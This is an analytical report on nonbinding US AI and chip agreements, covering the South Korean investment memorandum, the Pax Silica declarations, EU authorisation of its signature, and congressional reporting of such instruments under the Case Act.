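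Washington soon began to regain what it had lost. On 11 March, the day before the Assembly's vote, it opened an investigation of 16 economies, including South Korea, under Section 301 of the Trade Act. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reports that Washington has since imposed a 12.5 per cent Section 301 tariff on South Korean goods over imports made with forced labour, but that cars, chips and steel already covered by Section 232 are exempt.

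### Where the pledges stand

Japan is further along. In October 2025 the White House published a list of possible Japanese investments. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Understanding the Japan, Korea Frameworks* (2025) puts the total at about $490 billion. About $75 billion of that was for AI infrastructure, such as power systems for data centres, electronic parts and optical cable. Many of the figures were upper limits, so the list is a poor guide to what Japan will spend. The governments chose the New York plant in a third round of projects under the memorandum. Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026) reports that Akazawa, by then trade minister, praised the choice. Construction was due to start before the end of 2026.

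South Korea's investment company opened on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the company's first project, a $22.3 billion gas power plant at Encinal, Texas. The plant is meant to supply AI data centres and should reach full capacity in 2032. South Korea had paid a first $2.4 billion by early October, just over 1 per cent of the $200 billion. If South Korea covers the plant's whole cost, the project will use up more than a year's permitted payments.

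The White House valued the plans announced that day at $200 billion, including eight nuclear reactors and $54 billion for a gas pipeline and export terminal in Alaska, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to unveil $200 billion investment in US projects by S. Korea* (2026). The Commerce Department described the Alaska project only as a plan to work together. Ko reports that Trump has spoken of South Korea's participation in the project as settled and has threatened to double tariffs if Seoul refuses.

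South Korean officials also feared that the investigation into industrial overcapacity that the United States opened in March would push the total tariff above the agreed 15 per cent. In October members of the Assembly were preparing to question ministers about the projects' profits and risks. The opposition, which had voted for the special law, accused the government of rushing to commit money without enough protection against cost overruns.

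### How much pressure the Assembly was under

Among the AI and chip deals, the South Korean memorandum is the strongest test of whether a nonbinding text can put pressure on a legislature. Trump blamed the Assembly for his tariff threat and gave a specific figure. The next day, the ruling party cited the threat to argue against the opposition's demand for ratification, and the law passed within seven weeks without a ratification vote. Members were legally free to refuse, but doing so risked a higher tariff on every car exported to the United States.

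The reply is that the Assembly did legislate, since its members argued over the text for months and held a hearing before they voted. They secured reports on every project and a right of consent over those that are not commercially viable, which is more than Japan's Diet or the US Congress got from any of these deals. The Democratic Party had a majority and had planned the law before Trump complained, so the bill would very likely have passed without his complaint. The speaker, Woo Wonshik, presented the large majority in favor as cooperation between parties in difficult economic conditions, and business groups had their own reasons for wanting the bill.

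Pressure that came from tariffs is also hard to blame on the agreement's nonbinding form. Trump threatened tariffs on countries that had signed no memorandum, and he could have used the same threat to hurry the ratification of a treaty. The memorandum did add a pledge of a specific sum, which let him present a parliament's ordinary delay as a broken promise.

The threat probably affected the timing of the law, and helped end the demand for ratification, more than it affected whether South Korea would pay. In dropping that demand, Assembly members gave up a vote on the terms as a whole and kept one only on a narrow class of projects. The Alaska pipeline may be the first project to need such a vote. If it fails the repayment test, the government will need the Assembly's consent to fund it, and members will vote knowing that Trump has already threatened to double tariffs.

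## The Pax Silica declarations

On 12 December 2025, South Korea, the United States and five other countries signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a text of fewer than 500 words on AI supply chains that does not commit its signatories to any spending. South Korea had signed its $350 billion investment memorandum four weeks earlier. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, including the European Union. Governments have signed two more texts under the same initiative, one on AI policy and one on protecting technology and infrastructure.

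The State Department leads the initiative and wants to reduce dependence on China for the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. The initiative's architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who also leads the American side of the working group with the UAE. According to the Hudson Institute, he founded a forum that introduces technology investors to members of Congress. The declaration is not a treaty, though the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* points out that the Latin word *pax* can mean a treaty as well as peace.

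### What the December text promises

The declaration has eighteen sentences, and "we" is the subject of the main clause in each. In nine, the signatories recognise, believe or understand something, for example that a reliable supply chain is indispensable. In seven more, they affirm, declare, encourage, support, seek or pursue something.

The other two sentences come closer to a promise. In one, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the "full stack" of AI technology, which runs from minerals and chips to finished models. A government that tried and failed would still comply, as would one that refused a buyer it did not consider trusted. In the other, the signatories "intend to further strengthen economic and national security cooperation". This includes acting, but only "as appropriate", against "non-market policies and practices". American officials usually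 use that phrase to mean Chinese subsidies, though the declaration names no country.

The text does not use the word "shall", set a deadline, specify a sum of money or create a body to administer it. It has no withdrawal clause, which governments hardly need if they are not bound. More unusually, it does not include a statement that it is nonbinding, although State Department guidance suggests that one may be useful. The verbs make the intention fairly clear. The European Commission, the EU's executive, still checked with the State Department before confirming that the declaration is not legally binding, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

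Two passages concern powers that many governments already have. The signatories intend to enhance "investment security", which generally means screening foreign takeovers for risks to national security. They also understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Because the policies are "respective", each government keeps its own export controls. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, the same month its trade minister objected to American rules that apply in other countries. The declaration did not require the Netherlands to accept those rules.

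A minister could still cite these passages when tightening controls. In 2023 the Dutch trade minister could cite only unpublished talks with "international partners", and a published declaration with 25 signatories would look more persuasive. The declaration does not make any export depend on a licence, although Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital rules around the world, classifies it as an "export licensing requirement".

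### Who has signed

The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Qatar and the UAE followed within weeks, and India was expected to join soon afterwards, as Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported. Finland and Sweden joined before the initiative's second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026.

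At that summit the membership grew by about two thirds. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a report for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, lists the Netherlands, Germany and Greece among the European countries that announced their participation. It adds, citing the *Financial Times*, that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were to join the same week. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten new countries, possibly because the reporters counted at different times.

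| Text | Signed | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | From 12 December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains for AI |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | From June 2026 | 35 by August 2026 | Access to AI, and growth over strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 countries | Protection of technology and infrastructure |

The line on access is probably the most valuable part of the first declaration for governments that buy American chips, but American conduct since then suggests that signing gives them little protection. Britain signed on 12 December 2025, and four days later its officials confirmed that Washington had paused the Technology Prosperity Deal. President Trump threatened South Korea with higher tariffs in January. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, and the next day the United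 States issued a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips there.

None of these steps broke the declaration. A licence requirement is not a refusal, and the text does not mention tariffs or research cooperation. The UAE fared better, gaining licence-free access to AI chips in July 2026, but the administration justified this on the basis of the separate bilateral framework. Membership may have made the decision easier to defend.

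### The San Francisco Declaration

The ten governments that signed in San Francisco were the original seven plus Qatar, the UAE and India. The State Department called the meeting a Founders Retreat and described the result as "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The text refers to "Super Intelligence" supply chains, which cover roughly the same minerals, chips, data centres and software.

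Unlike the December declaration, the new text defines what the governments want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities. They qualify if a hostile actor who obtained them could gain a significant military or intelligence advantage, acquire "undue economic leverage" or endanger national and economic security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport and energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them.

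The definition covers more than most export control lists, which focus on military uses. The Dutch regulation on chipmaking machines, for example, is based on a clause of EU law that allows national controls on grounds of public security. A Dutch minister would find it harder to use that clause against a product if the only danger was that it gave a rival economic leverage. A government that wanted to control everything the San Francisco text describes might therefore need new legislation, which would give its parliament a vote.

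The signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". The declaration does not require participants to act if another is attacked or coerced, although this wording sounds like that of a military alliance. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the declaration has not produced a common list of controlled technologies or a binding joint regime for exports to China.

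The path to action consists of five proposed working groups, which would cover policy frameworks that favour innovation, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The first subject resembles the "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" in the American memorandum with Britain. The security and resilience group could matter most, because its officials might compare lists of sensitive equipment, as Dutch and Japanese officials probably did in 2023, and ministers could then adopt the results under powers they already hold. This is unlikely to happen soon, judging by the slow start of the working group with the UAE.

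The *Financial Times*, as cited by 凤凰网, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. It also reported that some EU governments thought the American proposals were too broad and feared they might limit their freedom to regulate technology. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still listed only the United States and nine other signatories, so the European signatures appear to have been at least delayed.

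### Money and projects

The largest sum connected with the initiative is the $250 million Pax Silica Fund. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it planned to allocate that amount of foreign aid to critical minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), a report by Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that covers US federal agencies, found that public records up to mid-November did not establish that Congress had appropriated money for the fund or that the department had committed or spent any.

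The fund may still have money, because Congress usually appropriates foreign aid in broad accounts, which the State Department divides among programmes after notifying the relevant committees. The department could therefore finance the fund from these accounts without a separate vote on Pax Silica. It said in March that it would work with Congress on the allocation. A dedicated sum would most likely appear in the annual spending act for diplomacy and foreign aid, one of twelve such measures described in the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026).

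The Panama project is more specific. On 12 August the department invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would begin in Panama, which had joined the initiative in June. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and speed approved cargo through customs. Applications closed on 20 August, eight days later. The federal listing allows up to three awards of no more than $50 million each but gives the estimated total funding as $0.

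Bureaucracy Times treats the zero as a discrepancy that needs explaining, not as proof that the money is missing. The department told applicants that the $50 million covered both the Panama pilot and possible expansion to other countries, so Panama's share could be much smaller. By 17 November the outlet had not been able to verify an award, a spending commitment or the start of work. Even with a finished system, customs officers would still apply national law to decide which cargo enters a country, but companies outside the trusted group would wait longer at the port.

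The initiative has provoked opposition in the Philippines, where the plans include an industrial and technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Demonstrators gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August. By November, when the San Francisco text was signed, tens of thousands of people were protesting, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

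| Project | Announced | Known progress by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million in US foreign aid | No specific appropriation or spending established |
| Silicon Highway | Up to $50 million, starting in Panama | Bidding closed in August, no award verified |
| Philippine hub | A site of about 3,000 football fields | Still proposed, with large protests |
| Working groups | Five | Proposed in the San Francisco text |

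In a statement explaining its spending bill for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee called on the State Department to produce a strategy covering Pax Silica, foreign AI technology and economic security. Such statements are not law, but departments tend to follow them because the same committee writes next year's budget. The strategy would not necessarily list who receives money or what each project has achieved.

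Helberg also testified to Congress in February 2026, two months after the first governments had signed. A hearing at that stage lets members question the policy and influence how officials carry it out, but is too late to change the text. In Britain, ministers did not have to lay the declaration before Parliament, for the same reason they did not have to lay the technology memorandum.

### Who may sign for the European Union

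Unlike most governments, the EU does not let its executive, the Commission, sign an important nonbinding text on its own authority. This rule comes from a dispute over Switzerland's contribution to projects in newer EU member states, which it pays under a nonbinding memorandum. When Croatia joined the EU in 2013, negotiators drew up an addendum to include it. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member governments, had authorised the talks. On 3 October 2013 the Commission decided to sign the addendum without asking for the Council's approval, and the Council sued.

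The Commission argued that the EU treaties make it responsible for representing the Union abroad, and that the addendum created no legal obligations. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this reasoning in *Council v Commission* (2016). The Court held that deciding to sign even a nonbinding text with another country means weighing the Union's interests and choosing a policy, which the treaties make the Council's task. It also held that permission to negotiate did not amount to approval of the outcome.

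The judges annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a valid one replaced it, as the Council of the EU's lawyers explained in *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union*. The institutions then worked out a procedure for these texts, which the Council's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) says was meant to ensure that the Council receives the relevant information and drafts.

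### From March to June 2026

For Pax Silica, the Commission first told the Council that it intended to open discussions with the State Department, and the member states' ambassadors took this up on 27 March 2026. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (2026) reached the Austrian parliament on 23 March, so its members had four days to press their government before the meeting. Other countries had already signed the text in December.

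EU governments disagreed about joining. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour and wanted the EU to present a united front, according to Newswav. Several EU countries had by then moved ahead on their own, which increased the pressure on the EU to join as a bloc. France and others wanted to know who would steer the EU's participation, how the initiative related to the G7's work, and whether the United States might use it to divide the member states.

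The Commission answered in a written statement to the Council, described in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It promised to inform the Council regularly and seek its guidance before meetings. It also stated that the declaration was "not legally binding" and did not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy, export controls or investment screening. Washington had given assurances that the initiative would complement the G7's work and not replace it.

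The statement reassured the member governments, but it is a promise by the Commission to the Council, and the United States did not sign it. If the State Department later asked European governments to align their export controls, they could cite the statement as a record of what they had understood, though Washington could reply that it had agreed only to the declaration.

The passage on chips is the weakest. The Commission said it was joining on the understanding that an EU–US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed access to advanced semiconductors, and that it would seek confirmation. The EU hoped to secure this access by signing the new political text, but was relying on an earlier one that is also nonbinding and doesn't guarantee access. The EU said in the joint statement that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and the United States said it would endeavour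 to facilitate the exports once Europe had security requirements in line with American ones.

Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026) reported that the ambassadors approved the signature without discussion on 3 June. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) lists it as a "non-discussion item" and notes that the Commission's statement was attached. Ministers adopted it on 8 June, according to the Council of the EU's *List of Adopted 'A' Items* (2026). Ministers pass an "A" item without debate because their ambassadors have already agreed on it, so any group of ministers can adopt one. The transport, telecommunications and energy ministers adopted this one at a meeting in Luxembourg.

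The Council of the EU's *List of 'A' Items* (2026) includes Pax Silica as its sixth item, with the description "Authorisation to sign a non-binding instrument". Anyone who read the agenda could see what the ministers were about to approve and that it was nonbinding. The Dutch and Japanese parliaments could not learn that much about the 2023 understanding. But there was no public debate in which France might have explained why it had dropped its objections.

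A spokesman confirmed on 25 June that a "senior official" of the Commission had flown to the United States to sign, and stressed that the Council had given a mandate, according to Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026).

### Why the European Parliament had no vote

*Treaty making by the European Union* describes the procedure for binding agreements. The Commission negotiates them, and the Council concludes them after obtaining the European Parliament's consent or consulting it. For nonbinding agreements, the 2016 judgment protected the Council's role but did not create one for the Parliament.

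The ministers' agenda of 8 June listed both Pax Silica and a protocol on sustainable fishing with the Cook Islands. The protocol is binding, and EU law requires the Parliament's consent for agreements of that kind. Oddly, the Pax Silica declaration did not need that consent, although it covers the whole supply chain for AI.

The judgment provides a real check, because the Commission had to persuade the member governments before it could sign, and France and others used this to obtain written assurances. No American agency needed comparable approval from outside the executive. But the ministers who give the approval are members of national executives, and many of their parliaments had no vote either. The Council usually legislates with the Parliament, but it authorises nonbinding texts alone.

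The Parliament can still question the Commission, pass resolutions and vote on legislation. On the day the ambassadors approved Pax Silica, they also cleared a revised regulation on screening foreign investment, which the Parliament and the Council make jointly. Members of the European Parliament therefore had a say in the binding rules on "investment security", but not in the declaration, which mentions it twice. The Parliament also has a say in the proposed Chips Act 2.0, which is meant to make Europe's chip supply more resilient. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a complement to that proposal.

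### The AI Opportunity text and the EU AI Act

The Declaration on AI Opportunity is a separate document with a wider group of signatories. ITIF reports that 35 countries had signed it by August 2026 and summarises its aims as expanding access to AI, encouraging AI development and use, and strengthening digital infrastructure. MLex describes a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

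That preference is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the EU's AI Act of 2024. The act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for systems used in areas like hiring and policing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A government could call this regulation proportionate rather than strict, and point to the act's provisions for testing new products under supervision. But American officials, who have criticised European technology rules for years, would probably read the declaration differently.

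The EU itself probably did not sign the second text. The Commission's notice mentions only the Pax Silica Declaration, and the Council had authorised a single nonbinding instrument on the understanding that it would not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy. Under the 2016 judgment, the Commission would have needed further approval to sign another text on a subject as sensitive as AI regulation. Individual member states could sign for themselves.

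A member state's signature would not change the AI Act, which applies directly in every EU country until the Parliament and the Council amend it. It could affect how that government's ministers vote in the Council on proposals to loosen the act. It could also affect enforcement, much of which falls to national authorities that have some choice about which cases to pursue first. Someone who wanted lighter rules could quote the declaration in either setting. The effect would be hard to detect, because a government willing to sign such a text probably favoured lighter rules already.

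### Arguments over joining

The main argument for Pax Silica is that no country controls the whole supply chain. Helberg told the *Financial Times* that chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries, 凤凰网 reports. A weakness in one can therefore affect all the others. A short nonbinding text let governments as different as Israel, Qatar and Argentina join within months, while a treaty with the same members would probably have taken years. The text also gave officials a reason to keep meeting while they found out which kinds of cooperation were useful.

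Europe makes too few advanced chips to do without American and Asian suppliers, so European supporters also argued that it can influence the rules better from inside the group. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* calls this "the realistic version of sovereignty". The writer Nina Schick, quoted in Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), thought the EU was right to ally with the United States on chip supply.

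French critics described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", a phrase Tao quotes from Euronews. They thought it contradicted the EU's policy of relying less on foreign technology. Ding Chun, director of the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that Europe might face American rules that apply abroad and have to buy more American products. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, and Science and Technology Daily accused the San Francisco signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain.

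The December declaration contains no promise to accept American export controls, and the Commission expressly reserved the EU's own rules, so the declaration does not support the claim that Europe has accepted those controls. Europe's dependence on American chips also predates Pax Silica, since the $40 billion purchase plan was ten months old when the EU signed. The warning is more persuasive about the later texts. The San Francisco Declaration calls for stronger enforcement and defines sensitive technology very broadly, and its working groups could turn these aims into detailed requests. A European government could legally refuse such a request, but it would have to explain its refusal to the United States, which supplies its chips.

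If the Commission wants to sign the San Francisco text, it will have to go back to the Council, and that gives member governments another chance to set conditions. The European Parliament can question the Commission before then, but it will not have a vote on that text either.

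## The US law that requires nonbinding instruments to be reported

Congress had no vote on the Pax Silica declarations, but US law gives it a right to see significant nonbinding instruments. Since September 2023 the Case Act has required the secretary of state to send them to congressional leaders and two committees, and to publish most of them. The first audit of the new rules found that the State Department had reported about a quarter of these instruments late. The auditors did not look for instruments that agencies had failed to report at all, and the period they examined ended in March 2025, before the United States made most of its AI and chip deals.

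### Which instruments count

The original act dates from 1972. A congressional subcommittee had discovered that the executive was making agreements on military aid and foreign bases without telling Congress, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of any binding agreement within 60 days of its entry into force, unless the agreement had gone to the Senate as a treaty. It did not require agencies to report nonbinding memoranda.

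Congress changed this in December 2022, after the research by Bradley and colleagues, in a section of the annual defence authorisation act. The new rules took effect on 19 September 2023. Two weeks later, the State Department issued *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023), amending its regulations to match, and promised a final version after public comment.

The act covers a nonbinding text only if it is a "qualifying" non-binding instrument (QNI). To qualify, the other side must be a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity. The text must also either be reasonably likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or be the subject of a letter to the secretary of state from a leader of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

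The law covers only instruments with a foreign counterpart, so it excludes the 15 per cent arrangement with Nvidia and AMD, which are both American companies. A written understanding between the Commerce Department and the Emirati company G42 could qualify.

Officials judge an instrument's impact on foreign policy using a list of factors in the department's regulations. The Congressional Research Service names five: whether the instrument is important to relations with another country, affects the rights or responsibilities of Americans or people in the United States, requires changes to American law, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole country, or interests Congress or the public. GAO lists two more, the effects on US state laws and on the budget. Officials are supposed to weigh the factors together and consider the whole transaction.

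Most of the AI and chip deals appear reportable under these factors. The UAE framework is important to relations with the UAE, and members of Congress have repeatedly asked about it. The memorandum with Japan links $550 billion in investment to tariffs that American importers pay. Pax Silica is more debatable because its text promises so little that it arguably creates no new commitment, though Congress has taken an interest in it.

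The agency that made an instrument is usually the first to apply the test. At the end of each month, the State Department's treaty office sends a standard request for QNIs to the department's own bureaus and more than 100 other agencies. It may discuss doubtful cases with them. Because an agency does not need the department's approval to conclude a nonbinding instrument, the treaty office may never hear of one that the agency considers unimportant.

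### The exemption for defence and intelligence

The definition excludes any nonbinding instrument made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency, so Congress does not receive even the titles of these instruments under the Case Act. The gap is probably large, because among the formal agreements that Bradley and colleagues collected, the Defense Department took part in more than twice as many as the State Department did.

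The need for secrecy does not fully explain the exemption, because the act already lets the State Department put sensitive material in a classified annex. Officials also told GAO that they deliver classified instruments to Congress on paper.

An instrument on military AI can still be reportable, because the exemption depends on whose authority officials rely on. The State Department reported the multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI as a QNI, citing the president's power over diplomacy. The act probably wouldn't cover a promise by the Defense Department, under its own authority, to supply an ally with AI software for drones, or an arrangement between intelligence agencies to share information about chip smuggling.

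### What a committee leader can demand

The chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of either congressional foreign affairs committee can make a nonbinding instrument reportable by writing a letter. The instrument then counts as a QNI even if officials think it has no significant impact.

In April 2025, the ranking member of the Senate committee used this power to request the text of diplomatic notes that the United States and El Salvador had exchanged the previous month. The notes concerned sending people from the United States to be held in El Salvador, in return for funding and in-kind support. The secretary of state included them in the QNI report for May, according to the Congressional Research Service.

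The letter may not have been necessary, since paying another country to detain people seems to satisfy several of the regulation's factors. But it meant officials could not argue that the notes were unimportant. It also came from a member of the minority, who could not have issued a subpoena.

The definition of a QNI includes texts still under negotiation, but the duty to report starts only when the text is signed or otherwise final. A committee leader who writes during negotiations can make sure that an instrument will count as a QNI, but apparently cannot use the act to see a draft. Receiving the final text also doesn't give the committee any power to block it.

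The same four members can also ask for the text of an implementing agreement or arrangement that the department would not otherwise have to submit. The department must answer within 30 days. This could be useful for AI deals that leave the important terms to later documents, such as the security arrangements for a data centre. State Department officials told GAO that they had received no such requests between October 2023 and March 2025.

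### From signature to publication

A nonbinding instrument passes through three steps, each with its own deadline. The last column of the table applies them to the Pax Silica Declaration, assuming it qualified and became operative when the first governments signed it on 12 December 2025.

| Step | Deadline | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible agency or bureau sends the text and its legal basis to the treaty office | 15 days after signature | 27 December 2025 |
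| The State Department reports the instrument to Congress | End of the following month | 31 January 2026 |
| The State Department publishes the text and its legal basis | 120 days after it becomes operative | 11 April 2026 |

The monthly report goes to the Speaker of the House, the party leaders in both chambers and the two foreign affairs committees. The Senate banking committee, which handles export controls, does not receive it. Its members would have to get the text of an instrument on chip licences from colleagues or wait for publication.

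The department has to report an instrument after it is signed and again after it becomes operative. Most QNIs become operative on the day they are signed, but the British technology memorandum did not. If the memorandum qualified as a QNI, the department had to report it to Congress by the end of October 2025. The 120 days for publication would start only when the memorandum became operative, and British ministers never confirmed that it had. The White House published the text anyway. If it hadn't, the department could lawfully have kept the memorandum off its website until the memorandum became operative.

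Some instruments go to Congress but not to the public. The exceptions to publication cover classified information and other material exempt from disclosure, certain military matters, the terms of some foreign aid, and texts that the government has published elsewhere. They also cover instruments that mainly set out technical details for projects under an already public agreement. This last exception could matter for chips, because technical details can determine which machines need a licence, as they did in the Dutch regulation.

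The act is also weak on unwritten understandings. Officials must put the substance of an oral international agreement in writing, but the act has no similar explicit rule for oral QNIs. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might conclude that Congress omitted such a rule on purpose. If so, a president could keep a nonbinding promise out of the reports by not writing it down. The American truce with China may raise this problem, because the governments published no joint text. The 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan came before the amendment took effect that September, so the department did not have to report it in any case.

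### What the auditors found

The 2022 amendment requires GAO to review the new system every three years for nine years. For its first review, published on 23 June 2026, GAO built a database of all 311 unclassified agreements and instruments that the State Department had sent to Congress under the new rules between October 2023 and March 2025. It compared the date of each report with the dates the text was signed and took effect. To check publication, it looked for a sample of 156 texts on the department's website as of 15 July 2025. It also interviewed officials from seven agencies about the delays.

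Eighty-eight of the 311 were nonbinding instruments, according to Hollis (2026) in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*. Hollis once worked in the State Department's treaty office and led the Organization of American States' work on nonbinding agreements.

| | All | Binding agreements | QNIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to Congress | 311 | 223 | 88 |
| Reported late | 29% | 30% | 25% |
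| Published by July 2025 (estimate) | 86% | 77% | 100% |
| Published within 120 days (estimate) | 53% | 38% | 78% |

The publication rates exclude texts that the department did not have to publish. They are estimates from a sample, so the true overall rate of on-time publication could be between about 47 and 59 per cent.

The department did better with nonbinding instruments than with binding agreements on every measure, and it eventually published every QNI in the sample. This is an improvement on the years before 2023, when the government had no central list of such instruments.

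In total, the department reported 90 texts late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reporting cycles. One agreement concluded on 4 November 2024 did not reach Congress until the end of March 2025. Such delays can leave members of Congress without a chance to influence how officials carry out a deal. If the UAE framework qualified, the report was due by the end of June 2025. An average delay would have pushed it to about September, when the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship chips to the UAE.

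Officials blamed the delays on slow post, late translations, staff turnover, mistakes, and discussions about whether an instrument qualified. The treaty office's database does not record which agency made an agreement or when the agency sent it in, so the office's staff had to search their records by hand to trace the 90 late texts to 19 agencies.

A more important limit of the audit is that GAO examined only what agencies had submitted to the treaty office and did not search for unreported instruments. Agencies need to reply to the monthly request only if they have a QNI, so the treaty office cannot distinguish an agency with nothing to report from one that forgot. The 88 QNIs come to about five a month for the whole federal government. That count could be complete, because the act excludes routine texts and most defence ones, but the audit is not enough to confirm it.

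GAO made seven recommendations, and the State Department accepted five. It agreed to track when agencies and its own bureaus submit their texts, regularly assess whether they arrive on time, ask for the legal authority behind each QNI, give staff a way to report violations, and make its website easier to search. The amendment had already required the department to create the channel for reporting violations within 270 days of enactment, but the department had not done so by May 2026.

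The department rejected a recommendation that agencies periodically confirm that they have submitted everything. It called this unreasonable and objected that the word "attest" in GAO's draft had legal implications. GAO changed the word to "confirm" but kept the recommendation. The remaining recommendation called for written procedures for publishing on time, which the department said it already had. GAO answered that the department had updated its regulations but had not written down the steps staff should follow.

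The disagreement over confirmation matters most for AI and chip deals, since agencies such as the Commerce Department negotiate many of them. An official who had to sign a statement that nothing was missing would have a reason to check. Hollis supports the idea, noting that officials build careers by negotiating agreements but get little credit for reporting them. Congress has tried stronger pressure before, barring agencies in 1988–89 and 2005–07 from spending money to carry out binding agreements they had not reported on time.

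### The same legal authority every time

The act requires a detailed description of the legal authority for each QNI, but the State Department attaches the same general statement to all of them. In it, the department cites the president's power under Article II of the Constitution to represent the nation abroad, including the power to decide "the form and manner in which the Executive engages in diplomacy". The department adds that agencies exercise this power day to day under the president's supervision.

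The department has usually been more specific about binding agreements. For some Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreements, for example, it cited two sections of the atomic energy laws. The difference comes partly from the forms that agencies fill in. Agencies are asked for the legal basis of a binding agreement when they seek approval for it, but the monthly request for QNIs covers only such details as the title, dates, participants and whether anyone has published the text. The department told GAO that it needed to change the form.

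The general statement is defensible, because a list of statutes could wrongly suggest that the president needs a statute to make a nonbinding instrument. The Congressional Research Service also notes that at least one appeals court has accepted that Article II allows the president to make nonbinding commitments to foreign companies, at least when they are consistent with the president's domestic powers.

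The act also requires the department to describe any new or amended statutory or regulatory authority it expects to need to carry out the instrument, which is separate from the authority to sign it. Here too the department uses a standard sentence, saying that it expects to need none. The State Department (2026) repeated both statements in the list of QNIs it reported on 30 January 2026.

This is the more useful information for chip deals. The Commerce Department needed no new statute for the July 2026 rule on chips for the UAE, but it had to amend a regulation. A specific answer about the UAE framework in 2025 might have warned Congress that a new rule was likely. If the State Department had reported the framework with its standard sentence, members would have read that no such change was expected.

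### The lawsuit over missing texts

On 6 March 2026 the Lawfare Institute, a nonprofit that publishes analysis of national security law, sued the State Department for failing to publish international agreements. The institute linked the failure to staff cuts at the department, according to Wilczynski (2026) in *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*. The case went to Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington.

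Lawfare alleged that the department began to abandon its website in early 2025. By April it had posted no international agreements from 2025, and many of the agreements it added by June came from the previous administration. When Lawfare sued, the department had allegedly posted no binding agreement that had entered into force since June 2025. Most of the agreements it posted that winter were six to twelve months old. The complaint named at least nine missing agreements, including a minerals deal with Ukraine and arrangements with Costa Rica and Panama on accepting deported nationals of other countries.

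The department asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that Lawfare had suffered no real injury and could have requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It also suggested that other agencies might not have handed over the texts, and cited a "major restructuring and reduction in force".

Boasberg rejected most of these arguments on 31 August 2026. He held that losing access to information that a statute makes public is an injury for which Lawfare can sue (*Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, LAW.co, 2026). The act makes the State Department responsible for publication and gives it "no escape hatch" if another agency is slow. He also held that missing a fixed deadline is a decision that courts can review, even if the department claims to be undecided.

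Lawfare may therefore pursue its claims that the department unlawfully withheld and unreasonably delayed the named agreements. The judge dismissed its broader claim that the department had decided to stop complying with the act. He said that a gap of several months might show a pattern, but that Lawfare had not offered enough facts to show a policy, and that courts do not supervise an agency's general performance. He also dismissed Lawfare's request for a writ of mandamus, a special court order, because its other claims could lead to the same result.

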